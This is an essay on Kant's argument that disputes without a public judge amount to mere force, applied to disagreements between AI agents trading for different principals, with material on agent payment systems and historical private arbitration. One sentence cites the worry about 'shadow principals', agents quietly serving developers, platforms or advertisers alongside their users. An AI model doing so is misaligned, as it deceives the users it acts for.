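# Kant on disputes without a judge, and arbitration between AI agents

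## What happens when two AI agents disagree and nobody is entitled to decide?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, negotiating or running software, with little human direction at each step. Its principal is the person, firm or state it acts for. Agents of different principals now trade with one another, and they will sometimes disagree about what one owes the other. Immanuel Kant argued in *The Science of Right* (1797) that where no judge is entitled to decide such disagreements and no power enforces the decision, even honest, well-meaning parties each follow their own judgment, and any force they use is mere violence.

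A buyer's agent orders 10,000 labelled images for $600 from a seller's agent, to train a program that recognises objects in photographs. Each image comes with a box drawn around an object and a word naming it. The contract allows at most 5% defective labels, and payment is due once a set within that limit arrives, but the contract does not define "defective". The seller's agent checks the set and finds 400 images with the wrong word, or 4%. The buyer's agent finds the same 400, and another 400 where the word is right but the box cuts off part of the object. It counts those as defective too, because they are useless for training, which brings its total to 800, or 8%. Both agents are honest and agree about what every image looks like, but they disagree about what "defective" means, so counting again will not settle the dispute.

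One side may yield. The buyer's agent can pay the $600 and throw away the images it cannot use, or the seller's agent can redraw 300 boxes, which brings the buyer's count down to 500. At the contract price of six cents an image, that is $18 of work, so a seller who wants another order will probably do it. Most small commercial disagreements presumably end this way, which is fine. But the result depends on who can hold out longer, and it leaves the meaning of "defective" unsettled, so the next order can bring the same dispute. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, ask whether bargaining between buyers' and sellers' bots will set off an arms race that favours whoever has more computing power, data and skill. If it does, which side yields will depend more on resources than on the contract.

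If neither agent yields, either can resort to self-help, which means enforcing its own claim without a ruling. The buyer's agent withholds the $600. The seller's agent cuts off access to the images, and perhaps to an unrelated service that the buyer rents from the same firm. The buyer thinks it has declined to pay for goods it never received and is being punished despite doing nothing wrong, while the seller thinks the buyer has taken $600 worth of work for nothing and received too light a penalty. Each side's leverage depends largely on the order of payment. When payment follows delivery, the buyer holds the money during the dispute and benefits from delay. When payment comes first, the seller holds the money and the buyer's agent has weaker means, such as refusing to order again.

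The remaining possibility is that a third party decides. A court can do so if it has jurisdiction over both principals, though a lawsuit over $600 will usually cost more than $600, especially across a border. The usual substitute is arbitration, in which a private third party whom the disputants agreed to accept makes a binding decision. Courts will usually enforce this decision, called an award, so the winner doesn't have to depend on the loser's goodwill. The parties can also put the price in escrow, where a third party holds the money until the agreed conditions are met or someone gives a ruling. Escrow removes the advantage of holding the money during the dispute, but an escrow holder told to pay "if at most 5% of the labels are defective" must still judge the same 400 boxes without a definition of "defective".

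An agent can be likely to decide well without being entitled to decide. Suppose another AI agent, better at judging labels than either of the two, reviews the set unasked and finds for the seller. The buyer's agent may learn something from this opinion, but it has no reason to treat the matter as closed. The seller's agent would have been in the same position if the finding had gone the other way. If both had agreed beforehand to accept that agent's finding, the same finding would bind them.

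### What agents buy and sell in late 2026

Orders of this kind are no longer far-fetched. In June 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for frequent and very small payments between agents, with more than 30 initial partners. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) describes the company's example of a merchant's agent that sets up an online shop by buying a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard video in which a maker of granola bars gives her agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign. The agent spends it on images, music, a script and advertising. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, told Roberts that the trade had reached "a bit of a turning point" because of mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Lambert is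 selling a product, so his statement is limited evidence of the market's size.

The largest reported figures come from x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent requests a paid resource, receives the terms of payment, and signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar. An intermediary called the facilitator then submits the signed transfer to a blockchain. Developers fill a wallet and the agent spends from it, without asking a person to approve each purchase. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that began at Coinbase. Agents had made about 1,500 payments there by the middle of 2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of the payments were for less than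 ten cents.

Most of those 138 million payments cannot count as evidence of trade between different principals. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days ending in June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money circled inside a closed group of wallets. Another 64% moved within groups of linked wallets, which may be a platform's ordinary bookkeeping but does not show one party buying from another. The value of independent trade was somewhere between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name, and $20.3 million. About 25,000 advertised services led back to 811 recipients, of whom only 249 had ever earned as much as $10. The study does not cover card payments, where consumer agents presumably do much of their shopping, so it cannot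 show an upper limit for agent commerce as a whole.

The size of the payments matters for disputes too. A ten-cent payment is too small to justify hiring a judge, but small payments can add up to a larger dispute. If the seller sold the labelled images singly at six cents each, it would take 10,000 payments, each too small to argue about, and the same 400 boxes would still be in dispute. The buyer's agent would also have paid already. As Ling and colleagues describe the protocol, the facilitator passes the payer's money to the seller and never returns funds, so a buyer who later finds a defect has to take it up with the seller.

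Some law already covers a dispute like the one over the order of images. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites existing doctrines under which a principal can be liable for selecting or supervising its agent carelessly. The paper also quotes the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's warning that agents are joining the economy with "essentially zero legal infrastructure in place", and proposes, among other things, a machine-speed system of adjudication. "Zero" is too strong for this case, since the law addresses who answers for an agent's conduct once somebody has established a breach. But the buyer and the seller have no person or body entitled to establish one at a cost that makes sense for $600.

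In practice, it may also be unclear whom an agent works for. Stocker and Lehr warn of "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms or advertisers, whose interests an agent quietly serves alongside its user's. In the labelled-images case, each agent is assumed to be faithful to its principal. This makes the problem harder to dismiss, because better-behaved agents would not solve it.

### Right and the state of nature

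Kant (1724–1804) taught philosophy at Königsberg in Prussia and is best known for his theories of knowledge and of moral duty. *The Science of Right* is W. Hastie's English title for the book now usually called the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*. It covers nearly every political subject he wrote about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*. The book deals with outward conduct, meaning what people may do to one another and what they may force one another to do. Motives belong to the second part, the *Doctrine of Virtue*. So the good faith of the two agents does not establish which of them is owed something.

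For Kant, a right is a claim that may be enforced. A creditor, in his example, may do more than remind the debtor of what reason requires. He may use external compulsion to make the debtor pay, and this is consistent with everyone's freedom, including the debtor's. A wrong hinders someone's freedom, so force that stops the wrong counters a hindrance to freedom and is itself right. So if the seller's claim to the $600 is good, the seller may make the buyer pay, but if the buyer's reading is correct, any such pressure is a wrong that the buyer may resist. At most one of these permissions exists, and each agent has honest grounds for thinking that the permission is its own.

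Kant describes a class of claims that are fair but that nobody may enforce. For example, a servant agrees to a year's wages, and the coinage loses value before the year is out. The servant has a grievance in equity, but the contract has no term on the point, so a judge would have nothing definite to decide by. The quarrel over "defective" does not seem to belong in this class. The contract leaves the word undefined, but the parties did agree on a limit of 5%, so a judge would have a term to interpret, however poorly they drafted it.

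The state of nature is Kant's name for a condition without public law, judge or enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as merely an idea of reason, and Kant himself adds "if it ever existed". It need not be lonely or chaotic, since Kant allows that people in it can marry, form households and acquire things by contract. But when they dispute a right, there is, in Hastie's translation, "no competent judge" to give an authorised decision, so everyone does "what seems good and right in his own eyes". A market where AI agents complete millions of purchases without incident could still be a state of nature in this sense. A court would not change that for parties it cannot reach.

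Kant's example of a borrowed cloak shows what a judge adds. A man caught in the rain borrows a cloak, and a thief steals it from him. Kant thinks that someone judging privately would put the loss on the borrower, because everyone would assume that he had taken on the risk. A court will put the loss on the lender unless the two agreed otherwise, because it must go by what is certain in the contract and cannot rely on guesses about what they had in mind. So two careful people can reach opposite verdicts on the same cloak, depending on whether they judge for themselves or as a public judge. Likewise, a judge of the labelled images would fix what "defective" means for both agents, on grounds that do not belong to either, and would not need to be better than they are at inspecting boxes.

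Kant contrasts the state of nature with a rightful condition, which has common laws, a judge who applies them and a power that enforces the judgment. In *Force and Freedom*, a study of Kant's legal and political philosophy, Ripstein (2009) quotes lectures in which Kant told his listeners to stop seeking right by their own judgment and to leave the law to a legislator and the verdict to a judge. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke had argued that people should leave the state of nature because each would be better off, but Kant held that they owe it to one another as a matter of right, whether or not they benefit. If two AI agents had named an arbitrator in their contract, the arbitrator would give them a verdict, but the law behind it and the force to carry it out against an unwilling loser would have to come from elsewhere, today mostly from states.

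Is Kant right to argue that, without such a judge, even honest parties can only impose their opinions on each other by force? If so, can arbitration supply the judge when the parties are AI agents acting for somebody else?

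## How does Kant argue that without a judge everyone lives under threat of violence?

Kant sets out the argument in a few dense pages of the *Doctrine of Right*, chiefly §8 and §§41–44. He does not number the steps, but there are five:

1. A right is a title to coerce, under a law that binds everyone alike.
2. Applying a law to a particular case takes judgment, and no further rule can replace it.
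3. Where two parties judge differently and nobody has authority over both, neither has to defer to the other, and each does what seems right to it.
4. A party that enforces its own judgment therefore uses mere force, which the other may resist.
5. People who cannot avoid dealing with one another must enter a rightful condition, and others may compel them to.

Kant's example of a creditor who may force a debtor to pay shows what a title to coerce is. The requirement that the law bind everyone alike comes from §8 of *The Philosophy of Law* (Hastie's 1887 translation), where Kant argues that anyone who declares a thing to be his own puts everybody else under a duty to leave it alone, and takes on the same duty towards what is theirs. Suppose the buyer and seller of the labelled images tried a rule that whoever claims a sum of money decides whether it is due. The rule would let the seller take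 the $600 and the buyer take it back, so it would not settle the dispute. A rule that sellers always decide would settle it, but would give sellers a power over buyers that buyers do not have over them.

Both rules fail because they rely on unilateral judgment, in which one party decides what both are entitled to. Kant wants to replace it with an omnilateral will, meaning a will that represents everyone it binds, as public law is meant to. In §9 he says that even if everyone in the world except one holder agreed that he should give up what he holds, theirs would still be a one-sided will, with no better legal title than his. Likewise, if every other seller in the market backed the seller's count of 4%, their agreement would not amount to a legal ruling against the buyer.

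### No rule applies itself

The contract over the images left "defective" undefined, but even with a definition the parties would have needed to judge particular cases. If they had written that a label is defective when the box cuts off more than a tenth of the object, they would still have had to decide whether a cyclist's bicycle is part of the cyclist, and whether to count the hidden half of a dog standing partly behind a wall. A clause about hidden objects would raise further questions. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, the chapter of *Force and Freedom* on this argument, Ripstein draws on Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* to make the general point. If applying a rule always required another rule, that rule would require one too, and so on without end. People do manage to apply rules, so at some point somebody must judge, without a further rule, that the case falls under the rule.

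Better drafting makes disputes rarer, as Ripstein grants. A court would also dismiss some claims without looking at the particulars, such as when a stranger to the contract demands that the seller perform it. Kant's argument concerns disputes in which both sides accept the rule but classify the case differently. These disputes need a single legal answer, since the buyer cannot both owe and not owe the $600. Yet neither the words of the contract nor the photographs guarantee that two careful readers will agree.

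The answer also can't be whatever one side honestly believes. Ripstein argues that a contract means what a reasonable person would take it to mean. If the seller's duties were only what the seller thought they were, the buyer's rights would depend on the seller's opinions. Even French law, which starts from what the parties intended, falls back on legal principles when their intentions differ. But the reasonable person is a standard, not an actual person, so someone has to decide what a reasonable person would have thought about the 400 boxes.

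The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives law a similar role, but for a simpler reason. As Ripstein describes his view, people do in fact disagree about justice, institutions have to settle what they cannot agree on, and Kant argued along the same lines. If so, the claim about rules and judgment is unnecessary, and the case for a judge gets weaker as people agree more, so that two firms that had agreed about every order for three years would hardly need one.

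Ripstein replies that Kant's concern is that a right has to hold whether or not the other party sees things the same way. Disagreement as such doesn't trouble Kant, since someone who "disagrees" that murder is forbidden needs restraining, and nobody has to accommodate his view. Even when people agree, their agreement is "mere coincidence" from the standpoint of right, and neither can hold the other to it once it ends. The two firms have been lucky to agree for three years, and a batch of badly cropped boxes could end that agreement tomorrow. This seems right, but it does not show how much a judge is worth to parties who will almost never need one.

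*Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature* (Slenzok and Trzcionka, 2025) discusses a harder objection to the same premise, from the political philosopher Billy Christmas. He argues that a community can share standards without a state, just as it can share a language. If everyone in the labelling trade counts a badly cropped box as a defect, a buyer who counts it as one is reporting a fact about the trade and imposes nothing on the seller. Christmas thinks Kant's other complaints about the state of nature would also disappear, because a private enforcer would then be enforcing a standard that belongs to neither side.

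Custom surely settles many cases this way, but Ripstein asks by what authority a convention binds people who never joined it. Benefiting everyone in the long run does not give it that authority, since on Kant's view nobody may force others into an arrangement merely because it is good for them. People can also disagree about how a custom applies. If the trade accepts a box that misses "a sliver" of the object, the parties can still dispute what counts as a sliver. Kant's premise requires only that such disputes can always arise, and custom does not rule them out.

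### Would honest people still need a judge?

Kant argues that neither party has to defer because people are born equal, in the sense that nobody may bind another person to more than that person may bind him to in return. If the buyer had to accept the seller's reading simply because it was the seller's, the seller would be the buyer's superior. Ripstein gives the example of two neighbours who honestly disagree about where their boundary lies. Either may give way, as one of the two agents might over the images, but neither has a duty to.

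Kant says that before there is a judge, a claim to land extends as far as the holder can defend it. He sets the limit of a country's coastal waters at the range of a cannon shot, which suggests that a country with better cannon would have a larger claim.

Hobbes and Locke see the trouble with the state of nature differently from Kant. According to Capps and Rivers (2024) in *The Postulate of Public Right*, Hobbes argues from self-preservation that people, who want to stay alive and are wary of one another, should submit to a single overwhelming power. Ripstein says the defects that Hobbes and Locke stress are practical, such as partiality towards oneself and limited knowledge. If those are the only defects, a judge is only one of several remedies. Others would be fairer or better-informed parties and anything that made cheating unprofitable, perhaps including a merchants' court with no state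 behind it.

Kant once came close to this view. His 1784 lectures on natural law survive in a transcript under the name of a student called Feyerabend. In a passage Ripstein quotes, Kant says that if everyone had "the same insight into right and the same good will", there would be no need for a civil state. People are not like that, so each may demand that the others leave the state of nature. In 1797 his argument no longer depends on people's character. He writes in §44 that however well-disposed people may be, they "can never be safe against violence from each other" before a public legal order exists, because each does what seems right to him, whatever the others think.

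Kant's earlier and later views overlap more than Ripstein suggests when he treats the lecture as a view that Kant later gave up. Capps and Rivers cite another student's notes, on the ethics lectures of about the same time, in which Kant says that in the state of nature "nobody can determine what is his right or not". That is already close to his view of 1797. The book of 1797 also still appeals to bad character. In §42 Kant writes that anyone can find in himself the human inclination "to play the master over others", and so need not wait for an attack before demanding security. Two sections later he reaches the same conclusion without appealing to bad character.

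The two statements also differ in their assumptions, since the lecture supposes people with both good will and equal insight, while §44 mentions only good will. People who always reached the same verdict would have nothing to take to court, so strictly both statements could be true. Ripstein's claim that even these people would need a state depends on his view that agreement is a coincidence and doesn't secure anyone's rights.

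Kant's reply to Hobbes and Locke does not depend on that extreme case. Removing bias and ignorance would not settle the neighbours' boundary dispute, since both were honest and both had walked the land. Capps and Rivers also find a more general objection to Hobbes in Kant's 1793 essay on theory and practice. Safety and welfare are things people happen to want, and people disagree about what will make them happy. If government exists to make them happy, rulers may impose their own idea of happiness on the people, and the people may rebel in pursuit of theirs.

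Hobbes and Locke do explain better why the lack of a judge usually hurts. Kant's argument contains no estimate of the damage.

### What counts as violence

Kant uses "violence" here to mean the opposite of right, so an act can be violent without injuring anyone. In §42 he derives the duty to leave the state of nature from the concept of right, contrasted with what Hastie translates as "mere Might as Violence". Force is violence in this sense when whoever uses it relies only on their own judgment. If the seller takes $600 out of the buyer's account on the basis of its own count, that is violence even though nobody gets hurt. A bailiff carrying out a court's order does not commit violence, even if he uses a good deal of force. The English word is an odd description of a reversed payment or a blocked account, and "unauthorised compulsion" would be closer to Kant's meaning.

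Kant distinguishes the threat of violence from actual fighting in a footnote to *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793, quoted here from Jonathan Bennett's modernised version of 2013). Hobbes had described the natural condition as a war of all against all, and Kant says that Hobbes "should have said a state of war". People without public laws over them are in that state even when there are no hostilities, because each wants to be the judge of his own rights and has only his own strength to secure them.

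Two countries that both claim a valley may go fifty years without fighting, but each keeps its half only because the other has not chosen to take it. This dependence on the other's choice is the threat Kant means, and it remains even if the other is friendly. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he calls the lawless condition one of injustice. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says it need not be unjust, and describes it instead as lacking justice.

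The problem extends even to self-defence. Ripstein imagines two people who each honestly believe that the other is attacking. Without a court, each can go only by his own view of who started it, and neither has to defer to someone who looks like an assailant. So both fight, each believing he is only defending himself, although the right of self-defence holds only against an aggressor. A court cannot help them at that moment, but it can decide afterwards that one of them was wrong and hold him liable. People can also agree on the facts and still disagree about whether someone was wronged. In another of Ripstein's examples, someone shouts and startles a person at the edge of a cliff. Everyone may agree about how loud the shout was but disagree about whether it wronged that person.

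Kant concludes that as long as people intend to stay in the state of nature, they do "no wrong or injustice at all to one another", even when they go to war. Yet he thinks they do wrong in the highest degree, because they are willing to remain where nobody is secure. His example is an army that accepts the surrender of a fortress and then mistreats the garrison as it marches out. If the same thing later happens to that army, it has no ground for complaint, but both sides have helped to destroy the idea that an agreement binds anyone.

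Much the same would be true of the dispute over the images if no court had power over either party and both tried to enforce their claims themselves. Neither could point to a ruling that the other had to accept. An outsider could fault both for refusing to put the question to a judge.

### Why a judge alone is not enough

For Kant, the state of nature lacks more than a judge. Ripstein identifies three defects in it and matches each to a branch of government: unilateral choice to the legislature, lack of assurance to the executive, and indeterminacy to the judiciary. Kant gave much the same list in lectures on ethics that Capps and Rivers cite.

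Indeterminacy means that a rule does not settle every case under it, which is how the dispute over the 400 boxes arose. A court settles such cases, and its decision is final even though it can make mistakes, because it has public authority to decide for everyone.

Unilateral choice concerns where duties come from, and Kant works it out through property. Someone who takes over an unowned field puts everyone else under a duty to stay out, even while he is away, without having asked any of them. Kant says in §10 that to acquire the field, the new owner takes hold of it and declares it his, and a common will obliges everyone to respect what he has done. At this stage, Kant says, the common will exists only as an idea. Without it, occupying the field and declaring it his would not put anyone else under a duty.

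A. John Simmons, who defends Locke's view that people can have property before there is a state, thinks Kant's followers treat something ordinary as mysterious. In a passage that Ripstein quotes, he argues that people change one another's duties by their own acts all the time. They write wills, register patents, occupy public tennis courts, buy rare stamps that others were saving up for, and lead groups of children along paths where others had hoped for quiet. Ripstein replies that wills, patents and public tennis courts presuppose public institutions, so they cannot show what people may do without them. He adds that buying the stamp and leading the walk create no new duties. Everyone already had to leave the stamp alone when it belonged to the previous owner, and the sale only disappointed those who were saving up for it.

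Ripstein is more convincing on the examples, but a defender of Locke could also reply that everyone has always had a duty to respect what others fairly acquire, and that taking over the field only gives that duty a new object. Slenzok and Trzcionka, following Christmas, describe acquisition in this way. Ripstein accepts the description for a person who moves to a new place, since others must then avoid bumping into him there. He thinks the field is different because others must keep out even after the owner goes home. Much of the quarrel between Kant and Locke depends on whether that difference makes it a new duty, which only a common will could create, and Kant mostly asserts his side without arguing for it.

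The question is less pressing for a contract, because the buyer and the seller both agreed to it. But in §14 Kant says that two wills together are still a particular will and cannot put a duty on everyone else. So although the buyer and the seller can bind each other, their agreement alone cannot oblige a third firm to treat the images as the buyer's property.

The remaining defect is the lack of assurance, a guarantee that others will respect a person's rights, which makes it fair to demand that the person respect theirs. Ripstein imagines a man with weapons and guard dogs whose neighbour has neither. Even if nobody disputes who owns what, the armed man can take his neighbour's goods without risking his own. If the neighbour still respects the armed man's property, he is restricting himself for the benefit of someone who does not do the same for him. Kant concludes in §8 that, without a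 guarantee, the neighbour has no enforceable duty to respect that property. He may still do so out of kindness or caution.

This resembles Hobbes's problem about who should go first. The seller will not label the images before the buyer pays, and the buyer will not pay before seeing them, so a deal that would suit both never happens. Trust between the two would solve Hobbes's problem but not Kant's, because whoever goes first would still depend on the other's good will, and nobody may force him into that position. Ripstein explains that a person still has a right after someone violates it. Someone who promised to come at noon and is late still has to come at a quarter past. Likewise, if the buyer keeps the images and does not pay, the seller still has a right to the $600, and a court with officers to enforce its rulings can collect the money. With this public remedy, the seller can deliver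 first without depending on the buyer's good will.

Ripstein argues that no branch can do its job without the others. Without enforcement, a party that obeys a court's verdict has no assurance that its opponent would have obeyed if the verdict had gone the other way. Without a legislature, judges and officers act on their own choice, and a judge who may change the rule to suit the case is no longer applying law. Without a court, every right the lawmakers create stays open to dispute.

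Kant worried early on that the state might be only the strongest party in the quarrel. In a note on Hobbes that Capps and Rivers quote, he sees only two options: people can be equal and free to wrong one another, or they can be subjects without that freedom. Capps and Rivers credit Jean-Jacques Rousseau with showing him a way out. If the law comes from the united will of everyone, a person who obeys it is not obeying anyone else's private will.

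According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant tested a law by asking whether a whole people could possibly consent to it. He did not require an actual vote. A law giving one class hereditary privileges fails this test, while a war tax that falls fairly on everyone passes, even if the citizens oppose the war. Ripstein contrasts this with private associations such as clubs, which have only the powers their members give them. A member whose aims change can leave, as a state can leave an alliance.

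### Who may force whom into a rightful condition?

In §42 Kant concludes from these defects that people "in the relation of unavoidable co-existence with others" have a duty to leave the state of nature. Co-existence is unavoidable because the earth is a globe, so people keep meeting. On an infinite plain, he remarks in §13, they could have spread out so far that they never needed to deal with one another. Once two people dispute who owns something, §8 allows either of them only to compel the other to join him under a common constitution. In a state of nature, a seller who was sure of its 4% could make the buyer come before a judge, but could not collect the money itself.

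Kant held Europeans to this limit. He asks in §15 whether they may use force to bring the peoples of America, southern Africa and Australia into a civil union, or take their land through deceptive purchases. The Europeans had gone there by choice, and he calls their excuses a "flimsy veil of injustice". It is not obvious how this applies to commerce, where people also seek one another out. A buyer can decline to deal with a particular seller, but once the images have arrived, neither can avoid the question of who owes the $600.

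Until there is a rightful condition, people have only provisional rights, which are claims not yet settled or enforceable because no public authority backs them. Kant's argument depends on these rights. At the end of §44, he says that if nothing were even provisionally mine or yours, there would be no duties concerning such things, and therefore no duty to leave the state of nature. *Kant’s Hylomorphic Formulation of Right and the Necessity of the State* (2022) observes that existing scholarship generally explains the need for a state through provisional property.

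Slenzok and Trzcionka argue that provisional ownership is logically impossible. They rely on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that a right in the strict sense always gives somebody else a duty, while a liberty does not. For example, two football teams are both at liberty to score, but neither has to let the other score. Kant says that in the state of nature nobody has a duty to keep off what another person possesses. A provisional right therefore comes with no duty, so it is not a right in the strict sense. If people have real property rights before the state, they do not need the state to create them, and if they do not, their provisional rights cannot give anyone a duty to found a state.

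Martin Stone and Rafeeq Hasan defend Kant by arguing that a person who claims a field demands that others respect his claim, so he would contradict himself if he refused to join a system that respects everyone's claims. Slenzok and Trzcionka reply that others may enforce a duty only if they have a corresponding enforceable right. If taking the field creates such a right, they say, it can only be a full-strength property right, which Kant says nobody has yet.

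A right to bring someone before a judge differs from a right to the thing in dispute. If two people quarrel over a locked box, each can have a right to make the other go before a judge, even though neither yet has a right to what is inside. The right Kant describes in §8 is a right to bring someone before a judge. He derives it from the claim that it must be possible to own things at all, because a ban on owning usable things would restrict freedom for no reason. It does not depend on anyone's title to a particular field.

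So the argument still holds, though Slenzok and Trzcionka are right that "ownership" is too strong a word for what people have before there is a state. Without a state, people may keep possession of what they have, resist anyone who tries to take it and refuses to live under a common order, and demand a judge.

Another of their objections is harder to answer. Christmas has argued that founding a state is as one-sided as taking over a field. Slenzok and Trzcionka add that a state can tax people and forbid them to hire rival protectors, which makes it an owner above all other owners. They think some people impose duties on others with or without a state, and that only experience can show where this happens more. They do not claim to have proved that people would be better off without a state, but they think there is a presumption in favour of staying in the state of nature until someone shows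 that states do better.

Kant answers that any state expresses the general will better than no state does. That will not satisfy someone whose country was conquered last year. Asking whether a whole people could consent to a law may show that the law is fair to everyone, but not why these particular officials should apply it. A private judge who offered to replace them would face the same question.

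## Have private judges kept order without a state behind them?

How often people without a common judge fight depends largely on what they have to lose, and some economists think merchants usually have enough to lose to keep the peace. Their favourite example is the medieval fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, where Flemish cloth sellers met Italian spice merchants. An Italian who found bad cloth in his bales after returning home could not easily pursue the seller across Europe. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how a private judge with no power to seize property might still get such a seller to pay.

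### A judge who can only keep records

Their model reduces trade to a choice between honesty and cheating. For example, two honest traders each earn $100 from a deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns $300, and the partner loses $200. If both cheat, neither gains anything, just as if they had not traded.

Traders who deal with each other every month have an obvious reason to be honest. Milgrom and colleagues prove that traders can also have reason to be honest in a large market where the same two people rarely meet again, as long as everyone knows what everyone else has done, because a cheat's next trading partner can punish him. But in their main model, where no two traders ever meet twice and nobody can tell how a new partner treated earlier ones, everyone cheats at every opportunity.

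A judge who keeps records changes the result. Each deal now has six steps:

1. Before trading, each trader may pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has unpaid damages on record.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A cheated trader may bring a case at his own expense, but only if he paid the fee beforehand.
4. The judge finds out what happened and orders a cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him.
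6. The judge records any refusal permanently.

Traders in the model won't do honest business with anyone who has unpaid damages on record. Checking a stranger's record helps deter him from cheating other people, so a trader might be tempted to save the fee and let others check. But only traders who paid the fee may sue, so each trader has a selfish reason to check.

Honesty then pays for everyone if

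(1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

The profit from one honest deal is set to 1. Q is the fee, C the cost of bringing a case, J the damages and α the profit from cheating. f(J) is what it costs the loser to pay J, which may be more than the winner receives. δ is the value today of a dollar of profit from the next deal, so it is close to 1 when deals follow one another quickly.

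The right-hand side means that damages must cancel the gain from cheating and be worth suing for. The left-hand side is the value of all the future deals a trader loses by refusing to pay. Suppose the fee is $20, a case costs $50 and the winner receives everything the loser pays. Cheating brings in $200 more than honesty, so damages must be at least $200. A trader who refuses to pay gives up $80 on every later deal, and if δ is 0.9, those losses are worth $720 today. Any damages between $200 and $720 will work. If deals are so rare that δ is only 0.7, those losses are worth about $187, and no amount works, because a cheat would not voluntarily pay damages large enough to deter him.

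The judge may be corrupt too. He could threaten to report falsely that a trader has unpaid damages unless the trader bribes him. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders may refuse if they expect one bribe to lead to more demands, and the judge then only loses his fee. The researchers found it harder to stop a real cheat from bribing the judge to hide the cheat's record.

The model also assumes that the judge always discovers who cheated. It shows how to get a known cheat to pay, but not how to settle an honest disagreement like the one over the labelled images, where nobody cheated.

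### The fairs had a prince behind them

The story has not held up well as history. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined evidence from charters, lawsuits and tax receipts, much of it in older histories of the fairs. They found that the supposed private judges were fair-wardens, officials appointed by the counts of Champagne. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, fine merchants and jail them. A merchant who disliked their ruling could appeal to higher state courts, as a Genoese did in Paris in 1306 after the wardens dismissed his claim for payment. Town and church courts also heard merchants' cases.

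Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs locked up merchants caught cheating, which fits badly with their model of a judge who can only keep records. They present the model as a stylised account of no particular time or place, so it can be sound even if Champagne is a poor example. Kadens makes a broader objection in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, arguing that medieval commerce had little room for a specialised merchants' law and that merchants had little need of one.

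The counts did, though, use the threat of exclusion where their officers could not go. In 1242–43 some men of Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants travelling to the fairs. The count wrote to the authorities there that he would ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation. The model relies on the same threat, but here a prince made it, and against a whole town.

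Having a state behind the judge was also risky for merchants. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, its officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods for the king's profit. Tax receipts from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99, and Edwards and Ogilvie blame royal policy for the decline.

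The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, are a more disputed case. They sent goods to representatives overseas, who could easily have kept some of the proceeds. The economist Avner Greif argued from their surviving letters that the merchants formed a coalition, in which a representative who cheated one of them would get a bad reputation and lose the business of the others. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reply that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their representatives. But they accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement.

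Greif had answered an earlier version of their criticism in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). He counted cases across all the available primary sources and concluded that the law played only a marginal part in long-distance trade. He also objected that many of the lawsuits his critics cited had nothing to do with trade. Both sides therefore accept that informal pressure and courts each played some role, but they disagree about how much. Even on Greif's account, these merchants could use courts, so we can't tell from their example what would have happened without any.

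### How diamond dealers settle disputes

The evidence on diamond dealers is better because the institution was still operating when researchers studied it. In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, Bernstein (1992) used the bylaws of the New York Diamond Dealers Club, court decisions and dealers' explanations. The club had 2,000 members, who had to agree in writing to take their diamond disputes with one another to its arbitrators. It received about 150 disputes a year. Bernstein estimates that 85% of them settled in conciliation, which would leave about 23, but she also says that 30 to 40 went to judgment.

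A member who obeyed an award could keep the matter secret. If he had not complied within ten working days, the club posted his photograph with the decision and notified the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. It could also suspend or expel him. Most dealers often traded at foreign exchanges, so a member who defied an award gained little by leaving New York.

Besides catching cheats, the arbitrators settled honest disagreements about what a stone was worth, using trade custom, common sense and some Jewish law. They gave no reasons for their decisions, and many dealers thought they liked to split the difference. In one case a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators made the accuser apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. So private judges can settle honest disputes, at least among people who have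 agreed to obey them.

New York's courts enforced the members' agreement to arbitrate and could turn an award into a court judgment, although winners rarely asked for one because the threat to a dealer's reputation usually sufficed. The courts also supervised the arbitrators. When a letter circulated in the club accusing one party of sympathy with the Palestine Liberation Organization, a court took the case away from the club's arbitrators, most of whom were Jewish, and had an independent one hear it. Bernstein considers reputation the main reason dealers obeyed awards. That may well be right, but nobody has seen how the club would manage without courts to enforce awards and protect mistreated parties.

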